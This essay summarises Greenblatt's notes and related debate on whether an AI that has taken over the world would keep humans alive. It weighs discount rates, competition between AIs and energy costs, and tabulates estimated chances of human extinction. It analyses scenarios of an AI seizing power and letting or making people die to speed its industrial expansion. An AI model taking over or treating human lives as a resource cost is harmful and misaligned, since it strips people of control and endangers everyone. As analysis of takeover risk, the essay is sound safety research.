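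Which kind of concern an AI would have probably depends on its training. If it had many separate drives that shared control of its resources, as people seem to, even a weak drive might get a small share. If it had a single goal that more matter would always advance, it would use everything for that goal. Nobody can yet say which is more likely for an AI able to take over the world, so the tiny size of c is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. An AI could also divide its resources among so many minor interests that each got less than a billionth.

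### When the delay would cost more

All these figures assume a patient AI, for which a galaxy reached in 30 billion years is worth as much as one reached tomorrow. An impatient AI would lose more by waiting. If it values resources 1% less for each year it has to wait for them, a one-year delay loses it about 1% of everything it values, some 50 million times the share that a patient AI would lose through lost galaxies.

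| Yearly discount rate | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (only galaxies lost) | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | about 1 in 120 | about 1 in 10 |

If an AI discounts the future at 1% a year, resources that arrive in 1,000 years have less than a twenty-thousandth of their present value. It would care very little about other galaxies and a great deal about the solar system, where Earth is its first source of almost everything. An AI that placed a value of one part in a million on people would let them die to avoid even a month's delay.

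Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the main reasons an AI's slight concern for people might not save them. But impatience would also make an AI less likely to take over, because much of what it wanted might have lost its value by the time it succeeded. An impatient AI would have more reason to accept a deal with people that quickly gave it something it wanted.

Competition between AIs could also give each one more to lose by keeping people alive. If several AIs held control together, one that stopped to build shelters would fall behind the others. They could avoid this by agreeing to share the work, which would delay them all equally and leave their shares of industry unchanged. People would be in danger if the AIs couldn't agree or couldn't check that the others were doing their part.

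Keeping people alive would also take a larger share of an AI's resources while Earth is its only base. Growing, processing, moving and cooking food takes about 30% of the world's energy. If an AI took over today's energy supply and left people that much, its growth would initially be 30% slower. That share would shrink as its industry grew, and if the industry doubled every year, the total delay would be about six months. If people kept half of today's energy, the delay would be one doubling, or a year. That is a severe loss in the first year but a tiny one compared with everything a patient AI could eventually reach.

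An AI could therefore give up less to keep people alive by waiting until it had built more industry. It would have the most reason to take people's food and power at the start, but it would lose little by leaving them enough to survive until it could spare the resources for shelters. This would work only if it planned ahead. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well, even those that take few resources, because someone still has to organise the work. An AI that slightly favoured saving people might likewise never do it.

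### How likely is it that people would die?

In his notes, Greenblatt also estimates how many people an AI takeover would kill. The estimates apply only if AIs with aims their developers didn't intend have seized effectively all power. They are based on his judgement, and he calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
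|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including cases where everyone does |
| AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including cases where everyone dies |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About a quarter of people on average, if expansion doesn't kill everyone |
| All causes | About 25% | About half of all people on average, including cases where everyone dies |

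To estimate whether people would survive an AI's industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that impatience, competition or neglect would cause this motive to fail at about 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some AIs might care much more about keeping people alive. That leaves an 85% chance that the motive doesn't fail, and multiplying the two 85% figures gives a 72% chance that people are spared. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

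Across all causes, the three chances that everyone dies add up to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects around 35% of people to die. That adds about another 25 percentage points, bringing the average share of humanity that dies to about half.

The 85% chance of a slight motive depends heavily on an unusual idea about trade. Greenblatt thinks that other beings might reward an AI for sparing people. The AI might meet aliens who cared about humanity and sell them the chance to help. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60% of that chance to trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences.

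A commenter replied that buyers might not be paying for people to live as they choose, and that some might want an unchanged copy in storage or a pleasant zoo. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell records of human brains to aliens, but doesn't think people mean this when they ask whether an AI would let them live.

Without trade, the outlook would be much worse. In a later comment, Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to devote more than one part in 10 billion of their resources to people at about 35%. That share would allow a delay of about six months, probably long enough to shelter people but perhaps not to keep Earth habitable. Replacing the 85% in the original calculation with 35%, and changing nothing else, would raise the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people from about 25% to about 70%.

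Greenblatt's numbers have also changed several times. In the earlier discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then about a third, and later perhaps 20%. After publishing the notes, he became more pessimistic about industrial expansion, giving a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of people and a 25% chance of something like extinction. For takeover as a whole, Christiano estimates about a 50% chance of billions of deaths.
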